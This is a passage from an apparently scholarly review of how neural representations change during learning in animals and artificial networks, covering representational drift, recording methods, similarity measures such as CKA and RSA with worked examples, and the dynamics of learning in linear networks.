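In two of the ten runs of the 410-million-weight Pythia model, the loss spiked and accuracy dropped suddenly, which did not happen in any of the other 48 runs. A researcher who had only one of these two runs might have described the collapse as a normal stage of learning. Runs without such a collapse also differ in detail. Van der Wal and colleagues compared individual answers across seeds using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, perhaps because the models all began with the same wrong answers, and then settled at about 0.5. Biderman and colleagues also cite evidence that the attention heads most important for telling word meanings apart are in different layers depending on the seed.

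Differences between seeds therefore give a scale for judging change within a run. If two checkpoints of one run differ no more than two seeds do at the same step, the difference may not matter for a general account of learning. PolyPythias seeds change both the starting weights and the composition of the training data, so comparing them cannot show which of the two caused a difference. Probe scores followed almost the same trajectories across model sizes, with an average correlation of 0.99, so it is reasonable to run several seeds of a small model before moving to a large one.

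Researchers should choose the reference stimuli before looking at the results and keep them out of the training data. A language model's representation of a word depends on the text before it, so the whole passage and the position of the word have to stay the same, as do the layer and any preprocessing. Researchers should also switch off any randomness or repeat it exactly. Oba and colleagues, whose models read text with noise added, scored every checkpoint on identical text with identical noise. The stimuli should cover distinctions that the network is likely to learn late as well as early, or the later part of the trajectory will look flat.

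An animal may learn from the reference stimuli every time it sees them, whereas a network learns from them only if someone updates its weights.

### Following one animal or comparing groups

A longitudinal study records from the same animals throughout learning, so each animal serves as its own baseline and the recordings can show which changes came first. A cross-sectional study compares trained animals with untrained ones, or groups with different training. *Cognitive experience alters cortical involvement in goal-directed navigation*, for instance, recorded hundreds of neurons in each of three cortical areas to find out how earlier training affected activity. A cross-sectional design does not require finding the same neurons again, but differences that existed between the animals before training can look like effects of learning. It also does not show how activity changed during training.

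In a longitudinal study, the animal ages, recording quality declines and the stimuli become familiar while the animal learns, so the effects of these changes can be mistaken for learning. The best design adds a second group of animals that is recorded on the same days and exposed to the same stimuli but not trained.

Researchers can sometimes follow learning in an animal without recording the same neurons each time. In the theories that Zavatone-Veth and colleagues review, averages over many neurons, such as the similarity between the responses to two stimuli, are enough to predict performance. If the neurons are interchangeable, any large enough sample gives a good estimate of these averages. But if one day's sample has a higher proportion of one cell type than the sample from the day before, the estimate can change even though the brain has not. To find out whether individual neurons changed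 their tuning, researchers have to record those same neurons again.

### Recording methods

Four methods are in common use. The figures below are rough and vary with the equipment and the species.

| Method | Typical yield | Time span | Basis for matching across days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic electrode arrays | Tens to hundreds of neurons | Months or years, though often only days or weeks for one neuron | Shape of the spikes |
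| Repeated two-photon imaging | Hundreds to thousands of neurons | Weeks to months | Position and outline of each cell |
| Functional MRI (fMRI) | Tens of thousands of small volumes of brain, no single neurons | Years | Brain anatomy |
| Intracranial recording in patients | Dozens to hundreds of contacts, sometimes tens of neurons | One or two weeks | Position of the electrode |

Chronic electrode arrays stay in the brain and detect spikes directly, with millisecond precision. The tissue moves slightly around them, so the same electrode may pick up a different neuron the next day. To track a neuron across days, software compares the shape of the spikes, their relative size on neighbouring contacts and the timing between them, but these can be very similar for two nearby neurons.

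For two-photon imaging, experimenters make neurons produce a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell, and scan the tissue with a laser through a window in the skull. The signal is slower than the spikes, but the cells are visible. Experimenters use blood vessels to find the same place again, and software then aligns the images and matches cells by position and shape. Other forms of calcium imaging cover larger areas. In *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) used a robotic device to image over 110,000 different neurons in four cortical regions during 47 days of maze running.

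Matching errors can bias the result in either direction. A wrong match looks like a neuron that has changed its tuning. If the software also uses a cell's responses to confirm its identity, it tends to reject cells whose responses really have changed, which makes the population look more stable than it is.

fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen across the whole brain without surgery, so researchers can scan the same person for years. Each of the small volumes it measures, called voxels, usually contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. A code could move from some of these neurons to others without any visible effect. The same limit applies to functional ultrasound, which also measures blood flow. *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* found that a map of eye-movement directions in the parietal cortex of two monkeys stayed stable for months to years,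 which leaves open how stable its individual neurons were.

Intracranial recordings come mostly from people with severe epilepsy, whose surgeons implant electrodes to find the source of their seizures. These recordings give rare access to single human neurons. Medical needs determine where the electrodes go and how long they stay, so the recordings suit learning that takes minutes or days.

### Changes that resemble learning

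Suppose a mouse learns that vertical stripes bring a drop of water, and its visual cortex starts to respond more strongly to them. The mouse may now pay more attention to the stripes or expect a reward when it sees them. It may lick, run or be more alert. The stripes may also have become familiar. Any of these could alter the response without a lasting change in how visual cortex represents orientation.

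Fear learning raises the same difficulty. *Multiple Approaches to the Investigation of Cell Assembly in Memory Research* describes an experiment that followed more than a hundred neurons in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, for six days. As the animals learned that a signal predicted something unpleasant, the neurons' response to the signal became more like their response to the unpleasant event. This change may be how the association is stored, but part of the similarity could come from the freezing and arousal that accompany fear.

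Experimenters can film the animal, measure its running speed and use its pupil size as a sign of arousal, then compare only trials on which these measurements match. They can control for familiarity by showing a second set of stimuli equally often without a reward, and for reward by giving the same number of rewards at times unrelated to the stimuli.

Recording during passive viewing removes much of the movement and expectation, but it can miss changes that appear only when the animal uses the information. Trained and untrained animals also need to be doing the same thing during the recordings, which they were not in the mouse study by Corbo and colleagues. Giving both groups a short passive block before each day's task provides a measurement comparable across days, and recordings during the task show how the animal uses the code.

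### Representational drift

Neural activity patterns can keep changing after an animal has stopped improving at a task. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, imaged neurons in the posterior parietal cortex for a month while mice performed a familiar task in a virtual maze. Their published dataset covers five mice and 182 sessions. How a neuron's activity related to features of the task, such as the mouse's location, was mostly stable within a day but changed greatly over weeks, while the mice performed just as well. Although different neurons carried the information on different days, the population had similar statistical properties each day, and stable information could be read from it for over a week.

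Representations also drift in sensory areas, which many researchers expected to be steadier because an odour should smell the same a month later. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2021), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, used electrodes to follow single neurons in the mouse piriform cortex, which receives odour signals from the olfactory bulb. A linear decoder trained to identify odours from the first day's activity performed little better than chance on activity recorded 32 days later. Daily exposure to an odour slowed the drift.

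These findings do not hold for every brain area, activity or stimulus. *Learning continually with representational drift*, a 2025 review by van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, reports that drift is generally fastest in the hippocampus and association areas and slower in early sensory and motor areas. Neurons in bats that fly fixed routes remain exceptionally stable, and face-selective neurons in monkeys can keep their preferences for months. Song-control neurons in zebra finches drift after sleep and when the bird practises alone, but hardly at all when it performs. *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024) cites evidence that the mouse visual cortex's responses to moving stripes were stable for weeks while its responses to natural films changed.

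Drift has several proposed causes. One is that synapses constantly appear and disappear, even without learning. Turnover alone would gradually erase what an animal knows, so van der Veldt and colleagues argue that it cannot be the whole explanation. They suggest that drift also reflects plasticity that repairs this damage and plasticity from learning other things. Schoonover and colleagues suggest that piriform cortex may be unstable because its connections lack an orderly structure. *Adult-neurogenesis allows for representational stability and flexibility in early olfactory system* uses a detailed simulation to examine whether new inhibitory cells in the olfactory bulb contribute to drift.

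Experiments have not settled how experience affects drift. Repeated visits to the same environment speed up drift in the hippocampus, but repeated exposure to an odour slows it in piriform cortex. In one study of mice, exposure to new environments slowed drift in the code for a familiar one, although new learning might be expected to disturb old codes.

### Drift in artificial networks

Artificial networks also drift if training continues after performance has levelled off. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, shows how inputs that a network has learned to ignore can cause this. His simplest example is a one-layer network, y = Wx, with fewer outputs than inputs. It learns by a Hebbian rule,

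ΔW = ηy(x − Wᵀy)ᵀ,

where η is the learning rate. The trained network keeps the directions in which its inputs vary most and discards the rest. Now split an input into a part r that the network keeps and a part s that it discards. The output is y = Wr, and Wᵀy gives back exactly r, so the bracket contains only s. The update becomes ΔW = ηWrsᵀ. It is zero if either part is missing, but most inputs contain both. Each one therefore pushes the weights slightly away from the solution. Later updates pull them back, though not necessarily to the same place, since any rotation of the outputs solves the task equally well.

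In a simulation with 50 inputs and 30 outputs, the network kept picking out the same directions, while its response to a fixed stimulus became less and less like the original. Drift was faster when the ignored inputs were stronger or more varied. In this network, the speed of drift is proportional to the cube of the learning rate, so halving the learning rate makes drift eight times slower. Pashakhanloo found a similar dependence on ignored inputs in networks trained by gradient descent. Random noise in the synapses would also cause drift, but with a different geometry, so recordings could in principle help distinguish the two causes.

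Networks that keep learning new tasks also drift. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, on 18 tasks in sequence. Without protection for earlier learning, each new task largely erased what the network had learned before. When training also included stored examples from earlier tasks (called replay), accuracy on nearly every earlier task stayed at 95 percent or more, but the correlation between activity patterns for the same task still fell to 0.59 over the full sequence. In an image-classifying network, penalizing changes to the first task's representation reduced drift and preserved accuracy on that task, but the network did worse on new tasks. This could mean that drift helps learning or is an unavoidable side effect of it, though the penalty may also have restricted the network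 in other ways.

### Separating drift from learning

Drift accumulates, unlike day-to-day fluctuations in attention or excitability. The simplest way to tell them apart is to compare every pair of sessions. Suppose the patterns evoked by one picture correlate at 0.7 when the sessions are a day apart. If the correlation has fallen to 0.3 at 20 days, the changes are accumulating, but if it is still 0.7, they are temporary. Comparing two halves of a single session shows how high the correlation could be without any change between days. A steady loss of recording quality can also lower the correlation over time, so the experimenter needs to check that responses are as reliable within late sessions as within early ones.

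A second check is to compare a decoder trained on the first day with one trained on day 30, testing both on day 30 data. If the old decoder fails but the new one succeeds, the information is still there in a changed form. If both fail, the information may be lost, or the recording may have become worse. A successful new decoder does not prove that the change was drift, because learning can also rotate a code. Stable distances between the responses to different stimuli do not, on their own, distinguish drift from learning either.

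Experimenters need to measure how fast the code changes when nothing is being learned. They can do this by recording for several weeks before training, or after performance has levelled off, with the same gaps between sessions and the same number of exposures to each stimulus. The exposures must match because they speed up drift in some areas and slow it in others. Experimenters can also compare the trained group with an untrained group recorded on the same days. If the correlation falls by 0.3 during ten days of learning and by 0.2 during ten days of stable performance, learning probably contributed, but its share may not be the difference of 0.1, because learning can also change the speed of drift.

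Researchers also need to check that an animal's behavior is stable, not just its score. An animal can stay at 90 percent correct while it changes its route through a maze or begins to respond sooner, and its neural activity may change with its behavior. Researchers can avoid this problem in artificial networks by giving them exactly the same inputs and comparing every output. They can also test directly how learning a new task affects the representation of an old one. Starting from one saved state, they can continue one run on the old task alone and another with a new task added, then compare how much the representation of the old task has changed in each.

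## Measuring how much a representation has changed

To measure how much a representation changed between two moments, researchers compare the responses to the same reference stimuli and compute a score. The score depends on which changes they choose to ignore. Nearly everyone ignores the numbering of the units, because it is arbitrary. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists the main changes that existing measures ignore: reordering the units, rotating the code, multiplying all activity by the same factor, adding a constant to a unit's activity, and applying any invertible linear transformation. The last of these can stretch the code in one direction, which alters the distances between stimuli.

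In the formulas below, A and B are the tables of responses at the earlier and later moments, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit. Researchers usually first subtract each unit's average across the stimuli. In the example of the canary, salmon, oak and rose, these averages are already zero.

### Six measures, one example

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two codes by correlating their dissimilarity matrices, which contain the distances between all pairs of stimuli. For the four stimuli canary, salmon, oak and rose, the six squared distances are 0, 4, 4, 4, 4, 0 early in training and 4, 6, 6, 6, 6, 4 later. Every later distance is half the early one plus 4, so the correlation is exactly 1. Two identical codes would get the same score, even though this network has learned to tell canary from salmon and oak from rose.

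Centered kernel alignment (CKA) does register the change. Its linear form is

CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. To find AᵀB, multiply each unit of one code by each unit of the other, item by item, and add up the results. Early unit 1 gives 4 with later unit 1 and 0 with later units 2 and 3, so the numerator is 4² = 16. Within the early code, the only product that is not zero is unit 1 with itself, which is 4. Within the later code, the three units give 4, 2 and 2 with themselves and 0 with one another, and √(16 + 4 + 4) is 4.90. The score is 16/(4 × 4.90), or about 0.82.

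Swapping two units of the later code only changes the order of these products. Rotating the code by 45 degrees in the plane of units 1 and 2 replaces the 4 in AᵀB with 2.83 and −2.83, whose squares also add up to 16. The denominator doesn't change either, so the score stays at 0.82.

RSA and CKA are equivalent after mean-centring (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026, *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*). In the example, removing the row and column averages from both tables of squared distances and then taking the cosine between them gives 0.82 again.

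Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the units in A and a weighted sum of the units in B that correlate as strongly as possible across the stimuli. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the pairs before it. The usual score is the average correlation, (ρ₁ + … + ρ_c)/c, where c is the number of dimensions in the smaller code. The early code has one dimension, which unit 1 of the later code matches perfectly, so the score is 1.

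A plain average of the correlations gives a direction that carries almost no activity as much influence as the most important one. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) first keeps only the directions with the most variance, usually enough to cover 99 percent of it, and then applies CCA. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) instead uses a weighted average, Σαᵢρᵢ, which gives more weight to directions that account for more of the original activity. The weight αᵢ is proportional to Σⱼ|⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩|, where hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum of unit activities and zⱼ is the activity of unit j, both measured across the stimuli.

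Procrustes distance measures the difference that remains between two codes, A and B, after rotating or reflecting B to fit A as closely as possible. It is the smallest value of ‖A − BQ‖² over all rotations and reflections Q. The distance between the early and later codes is 4, all of it from the new activity in units 2 and 3.

Linear prediction estimates B from A using any weights M, and the score is the share of variance explained, R² = 1 − min‖B − AM‖²/‖B‖². Many brain alignment scores use the same idea. The score depends on which code is used to predict the other. The later code predicts the early one perfectly, while the early code explains only half the variance in the later one (4 out of 8). Together, these results show that the network kept its old distinction and added something new.

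Decoder accuracy is the share of test items that a decoder classifies correctly, so it measures only how well the decoder can make one chosen distinction from the neural code.

| Measure | Early compared with later | Changes it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of dissimilarity matrices | 1.00 | Rotation, reordering, shifts, overall scale, a constant added to all distances |
| Linear CKA | 0.82 | Rotation, reordering, shifts, overall scale |
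| Mean CCA | 1.00 | Shifts and any invertible linear transformation |
| Procrustes distance | 4 (identical codes score 0) | Rotation, reordering, shifts |
| Linear prediction | 1.00 for early from later, 0.50 for later from early | Shifts and any invertible linear transformation of the predicting code |
| Decoder accuracy | Animal or plant: 100% both times. Canary or salmon: 50%, then 100% | Anything that leaves the chosen distinction equally easy to read |

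Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed a test for such measures in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different starting weights. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer in another copy was the one at the same depth. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3 percent of the time, linear regression 45.4 percent, the weighted form of CCA 11.1 percent and mean CCA 1.4 percent. In transformers, all the measures did reasonably well. The test assumes that layers at the same depth do the same job, which is plausible for networks with the same architecture but not guaranteed.

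### Comparing every checkpoint with every other

To follow one layer through training, researchers can compute its responses to the reference stimuli at every checkpoint and compare the responses from every pair of checkpoints. The table below gives CKA scores for each pair of four moments. "Halfway" is a code in which units 2 and 3 respond at half their later strength, and "rotated" is the later code after the 45-degree rotation.

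| | Early | Halfway | Later | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Halfway | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Later | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rotated | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each row compares one checkpoint with all the others. The top row shows how far the layer has moved from its starting point, and the bottom row shows how it approaches its final state. A square block of high values along the diagonal marks a period of little change, as between the last two checkpoints here. A sharp edge between two blocks marks a transition.

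The CKA score between the early and halfway checkpoints is 0.98, even though, without noise, a decoder cannot distinguish canary from salmon at the early checkpoint but does so perfectly at the halfway one. The score stays high because CKA weights each direction by its variance, and units 2 and 3 still carry little activity compared with unit 1. A matrix of these scores can therefore fail to show a new distinction that the network already uses.

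### Lower layers settle first

Raghu and colleagues applied this approach to two image networks in 2017. They compared every layer at several points in training with every layer of the finished network. Layers near the input reached their final representations first and higher layers followed, except for the very top layers. They then stopped updating the lower layers one by one during training. This saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images, which suggests those layers had little left to learn.

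Morcos and colleagues found the same order in recurrent networks trained to predict text. According to Google's *How Can Neural Network Similarity Help Us Understand Training and Generalization?* (2018), layers closer to the input approached their final representations earlier. Morcos and colleagues also found that many of the canonical correlations kept changing well after performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that settled earliest stayed stable for the rest of training, while the 100 least settled kept varying. They concluded that the unsettled directions were probably noise that the task did not require. Plain CCA can therefore show a layer still changing long after the directions the task needs have stabilized.

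A layer can also settle early because it needs little change. In the differently initialised networks discussed next, the first layers were already similar before training, because an untrained early layer computes a nearly linear function of the image. Lower layers may therefore settle first partly because they start closer to their final state.

### Convergence within the first epoch

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, asked when independently trained networks become alike. They trained pairs of networks that differed only in random seed, using four convolutional designs (ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19). Training lasted 100 epochs on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, or 80 epochs on ImageNet, which has over a million larger ones. They saved the weights after each epoch and compared corresponding layers over the first ten epochs.

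One study compared two layers by mapping the units of one onto the units of the other in three ways. The strictest mapping only paired units, the next allowed rotations and reflections (Procrustes), and the most flexible allowed any linear transformation. The score was the correlation between the mapped responses and the actual ones, averaged over five rounds of cross-validation.

In the trained networks, a linear mapping did only slightly better than a rotation, so rotation removed most of the difference between networks that could be removed. Simply pairing units also worked fairly well, with scores from 0.20 to 0.72 across the layers of ResNet18 on ImageNet. When the researchers first applied a random rotation to one network's representation, the range fell to 0.15 to 0.58, so the two networks had partly learned the same individual units. Vision transformers showed no such preference for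 particular units.

Nearly all the convergence, measured with Procrustes, occurred within the first epoch, long before accuracy peaked. The result was the same when the researchers compared each checkpoint with a fully trained network, and it also held for vision transformers and a network trained without labels. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the early convergence to the image statistics, architecture and early training dynamics that the networks share from the outset. They argue against the common view that networks become alike because a difficult task has few good solutions.

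The study timed convergence only coarsely, with one checkpoint per epoch. One epoch of ImageNet contains more than a million training examples, and a network learns a great deal about the task from them, so the study cannot show whether convergence came before most of that learning or along with it. The network trained without labels is stronger evidence that labels are unnecessary, although it too had a task to optimise. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures may miss subtle later changes that matter for the task.

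Measured similarity also depends on the choice of images. On 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches and silhouettes, early layers were about as similar across networks as on unaltered images, but later layers diverged, most of all on the sets where accuracy was lowest. Reference stimuli that resemble the training data can therefore make two networks look more alike than they are.

### Change after the training data are fitted

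Representations can keep changing after a network has stopped making errors on its training data. In *How Does Perfect Fitting Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) trained image networks for 4,000 epochs. The networks fitted their training images perfectly from about epoch 1,000. The learning rate was small and constant, so the patterns they found could not come from a falling learning rate. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they compared the representations at every pair of epochs using CKA.

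In a vision transformer, the matrices showed a transition near epoch 1,000 throughout the network, followed by a block of similar representations. The ResNet's blocks were fainter, except when the researchers gave 20 percent of the training images wrong labels. With the wrong labels, the error on new images fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. The deeper layers also changed much more than with correct labels. Decoders trained on each layer supported a link between these changes and double descent, since only those on the deepest block of layers clearly showed the same pattern.

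Unexpectedly, after the ResNet had fitted its training data, its first layer became more similar to its random starting state than to its state at the epochs that generalised well before fitting. This did not happen in narrower networks. To check the result with a different measure, Sharon and Dar trained a separate decoder at each checkpoint and counted how often two decoders gave the same answer at 2,500 points on each of 500 planes through the space of images. By this measure, the first layer also moved back towards its random state, but it differed from that state again by the end of training. The CKA scores had not shown this later change.

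### The length of the path

Two networks can begin and end with similar representations but change by very different amounts along the way. Krishnagopal (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, measured this by adding up the steps between checkpoints. The method summarises each checkpoint by how activity varies across units, ρ = HᵀH/tr(HᵀH), where H holds the centred responses and tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries. The Bures distance between two such summaries ρ and σ is

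d = √(2 − 2F), with F = tr√(√ρ σ √ρ).

In the four-item example, all the tables are diagonal, so F is the sum of the square roots of the products of matching entries. The early code has the entries (1, 0, 0), the halfway code (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the later code (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The direct distance from early to later is 0.765, and the route through the halfway code is 0.460 + 0.320 = 0.780. Krishnagopal divides the length of the route by the direct distance and calls the result the tortuosity of the path, which is about 1.02 here and would be 1 for a perfectly direct route.

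This distance and CKA ignore different changes. A rotation of the code between two checkpoints generally counts as movement. But ρ contains no information about individual stimuli, so the canary and the oak could exchange patterns without changing the distance.

Krishnagopal trained small networks to judge whether the number of positive inputs, out of k, was odd or even, and stopped each run when it first reached 75 percent accuracy on validation data. The average tortuosity was 1.01 for one input, 1.72 for two, 1.87 for three and 4.18 for four. Tortuosity also rose with the number of factors in image networks, and it still rose when all runs had the same length. Networks therefore seem to take less direct paths when a task requires them to combine more factors.

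Across 30 seeds, networks with more tortuous paths changed more during 30 further epochs and were more sensitive to small changes in their weights, even after Krishnagopal controlled for the number of factors. The direct distance from start to finish did not predict either outcome. These results are correlations, and networks that are still changing quickly when the measurement ends might have both longer paths and more later change. Path length also depends on checkpoint spacing, so comparisons between runs need the same spacing.

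Quantum Fisher information, which comes from the same geometry, measures how strongly a small change in each input factor moves ρ. In a task where only two of eight inputs mattered, those two accounted for 0.22 of the total sensitivity before training, close to the 0.25 expected by chance, and 0.93 afterwards. Krishnagopal found this without using labels or a decoder, though sensitivity to a factor does not prove that the network uses it.

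### Too few stimuli and noisy responses

Some measures fail when there are too few stimuli for the number of units. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure that ignores every invertible linear transformation cannot distinguish between codes that have as many independent dimensions as there are stimuli. For example, four items with their average removed can span at most three dimensions, and the four-item code discussed later spans all three. CCA therefore gives it a score of 1 against any other code for the same items, including a random one.

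CKA still works in this situation, but its scores are too high. For two unrelated codes of pure noise, each with p units and n stimuli, the numerator is about p²n and the denominator about pn(n + p), so the score is about p/(n + p). That is 0.09 with 100 units and 1,000 stimuli, but 0.91 with 1,000 units and 100 stimuli. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this bias. Researchers can use an unbiased estimator, or shuffle the order of the stimuli in one code and recompute the score to estimate what would be expected by chance. Sharon and Dar computed CKA in batches of 512 images, far fewer than the number of units in their ResNet's first layer, so the near-perfect scores for that layer may be partly inflated.

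Biological responses to the same stimulus vary from trial to trial, and this noise inflates the measured distances between patterns. Suppose an experimenter averages m trials for each stimulus, and each of p neurons has a trial-to-trial variance of σ². The noise then adds 2pσ²/m to the expected squared distance between any two stimuli, even if their true patterns are identical. With 100 neurons, a variance of 1 and 10 trials, it adds 20. If an animal's responses become more reliable as it learns, the measured distances shrink even if the average patterns stay the same. To avoid this, the experimenter can split the trials in half, calculate the difference between the two patterns in each half, multiply the two differences neuron by neuron, and sum the products. If the noise in the two halves is independent, it adds zero on average.

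### Symmetric stimuli

Even with perfect data, a dissimilarity matrix can change when nothing relevant to the task has changed. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show this with four direction-sensitive neurons whose preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. If the preferred directions are rotated together by any angle φ, a suitably adjusted linear readout still recovers every stimulus direction perfectly.

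If four stimuli are at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and φ is 0, each stimulus activates only one neuron, which is different for each stimulus. If φ is 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two neurons at 0.71, and neighbouring stimuli share one of them. The similarity between neighbours (the sum of the products of their responses) is sin φ cos φ, which ranges from 0 to 0.5. CKA between the arrangements at φ = 0 and φ = 45 degrees is 0.82. The early and later four-item codes have the same CKA score, although in that case the network had learned two new distinctions.

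The two arrangements are equivalent only for tasks that treat all directions alike. They differ for an animal that has to distinguish the stimuli at 0 and 180 degrees from those at 90 and 270, because a linear decoder can easily separate the two pairs at 0 degrees, but no linear decoder can at 45 degrees.

A larger population reduces the problem when neurons have broad tuning. If each neuron responds to half of all directions and the number of neurons n is a multiple of four, the normalised similarity varies over a range of (2/n)tan(π/n), which is 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen. With narrow tuning, the effect can remain large even in a large population. Training can also bring the effect back. In one simulation, the preferred directions of 15 neurons converged on just four, which then kept drifting, and the similarities between stimuli drifted with them.

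Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 networks to reproduce rotated versions of a single handwritten Japanese character. CKA between two networks fell as the difference in their φ grew (a correlation of −0.91), but a network's reproduction error had almost no correlation with its φ (0.03). Researchers who know the symmetry could try every shift of the stimulus labels and keep the best match, but there is no general solution yet for cases where the symmetry is unknown.

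### Similar function, different representation

A similarity score can be a poor guide to a network's function. In the earlier example, doubling unit 1 and halving its outgoing weights leaves every prediction unchanged, yet the altered code has a CKA of 0.90 with the original later code and 0.98 with the early code. By this measure, the altered network is closer to the early network, which cannot tell a canary from a salmon, than to the later network, which makes the same predictions.

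Braun and colleagues worked out the full set of such alternatives for two-layer linear networks that have reached the lowest possible error. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the predictions unchanged. If a solution only has to fit the training data, its hidden layer can take almost any form. In one example, the hidden patterns of the items form the outline of an elephant. Conversely, changing W₂ alone alters the function but not the hidden patterns.

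When simulated networks moved at random through these solutions, RSA correlations involving unconstrained solutions fluctuated unpredictably, even between networks with the same function. How well one network linearly predicted another depended more on the type of solution than on whether the two had the same function. An unconstrained code tends to have more dimensions, so it can predict a simpler code well even if the two networks have different functions.

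RSA was reliable among solutions that keep hidden activity and output weights as small as possible, because the task then fixes how similar the hidden responses to different stimuli are. Noise in the weights favours these solutions, because errors in W₂ change the output more when hidden activity is large, and errors in W₁ change it more when W₂ is large.

The proof covers only linear networks and does not establish which solutions training will find. For nonlinear networks, the evidence comes from simulations. A network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from small starting weights had a representation that reflected the task. Braun and colleagues then reshaped its hidden activity into a picture of two elephants without changing any of its classifications of the training images. Ordinary training may therefore produce more informative representations than the worst case suggests,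 but researchers have to check this for their own networks.

Differences in outputs are easier to interpret. Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone explains the difference.

Measures can also fail to separate codes that solve a task in different ways. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino compared networks that had reshaped their representations during learning with networks that had stayed close to their random starting weights. The two kinds were almost identical under the Procrustes measure. Their own measure, which compares how far the hidden pattern moves when the input changes slightly in each direction, clearly separated them. It requires either the network itself or a very dense sample of stimuli, so it is harder to use with brain recordings.

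### Choosing a measure

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Has the overall arrangement of the stimuli changed? | Linear CKA, corrected for bias, or Procrustes |
| Do the same units still respond to the same stimuli? | Direct unit-by-unit correlation, or pairing of units between two networks |
| Can the system now make a particular distinction? | A decoder trained afresh at each checkpoint |
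| Would an unchanged readout still work? | A decoder trained once and then kept fixed |
| Has new information appeared or old information gone? | Linear prediction in both directions |
| How direct was the route? | Path length divided by start-to-end distance |
| Has behaviour changed? | The outputs themselves |

Combining several measures can show what kind of change took place. If individual units no longer match but Procrustes distance is near zero, the code has rotated or moved to other units. If Procrustes distance is large but each code predicts the other perfectly, learning has stretched or compressed existing distinctions, as when unit 1 doubles its activity. If the later code predicts the earlier one but not the reverse, learning has added something to the code.

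## What theory predicts about the order of learning

The measures in the previous section can show that a network separated animals from plants before canaries from salmon, but not why. Saxe and colleagues explained this order for linear networks by solving the equations of learning exactly. Their solution predicts when each distinction appears and how quickly it forms.

### Learning one mode at a time

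When the learning rate is small, the weights hardly move between one example and the next, so only the average change matters. It depends on two tables. Σʸˣ, the average of yxᵀ, records how strongly each property goes with each input, and Σˣ, the average of xxᵀ, records how the inputs go with one another. On average, the weights change as

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σʸˣ − W₂W₁Σˣ) and τ dW₂/dt = (Σʸˣ − W₂W₁Σˣ)W₁ᵀ,

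where τ is a time constant that grows as the learning rate shrinks. Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong, in which case Σˣ drops out.

The singular value decomposition splits Σʸˣ into modes. Each mode links a pattern across items with a pattern across properties and has a strength s. In the four-item example, one mode links the contrast between animals and plants with the contrast between moving and having roots, and another links the contrast between canary and salmon with flying.

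If the weights start small, the modes develop almost independently. Each behaves like a chain of two weights, u below and v above, and the product a = uv is the amount of the mode that the network has learned. The equations become τ du/dt = v(s − uv) and τ dv/dt = u(s − uv). If u and v start equal, they stay equal, so

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

The solution, starting from a₀, is

a(t) = sE/(E − 1 + s/a₀), with E = exp(2st/τ).

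This is an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow at first because it is proportional to a, which is still tiny, and it stops when a reaches s. The network has learned half of the mode when E = s/a₀ − 1. With a₀ = 0.01, this takes τ ln(199)/4, or about 1.32τ, when s = 2, and τ ln(99)/2, or about 2.30τ, when s = 1.

A network with one layer of weights has no such chain. A single weight b follows τ db/dt = s − b, so starting from zero it grows as b(t) = s(1 − e^(−t/τ)). It reaches half its final value at about 0.69τ, whatever s is. The table shows how much of each mode the two networks have learned.

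| Time | Two layers, s = 2 | Two layers, s = 1 | One layer, either mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5τ | 4% | 3% | 39% |
| 1τ | 22% | 7% | 63% |
| 1.5τ | 67% | 17% | 78% |
| 2τ | 94% | 36% | 86% |
| 3τ | over 99% | 80% | 95% |

Smaller starting weights make the change look more sudden because they delay the transition without changing its length. For s = 2, reducing a₀ from 0.01 to 0.0001 delays the halfway point from 1.32τ to 2.48τ, but the rise from 10 to 90 percent takes τ ln(81)/(2s), or 1.10τ, in both cases.

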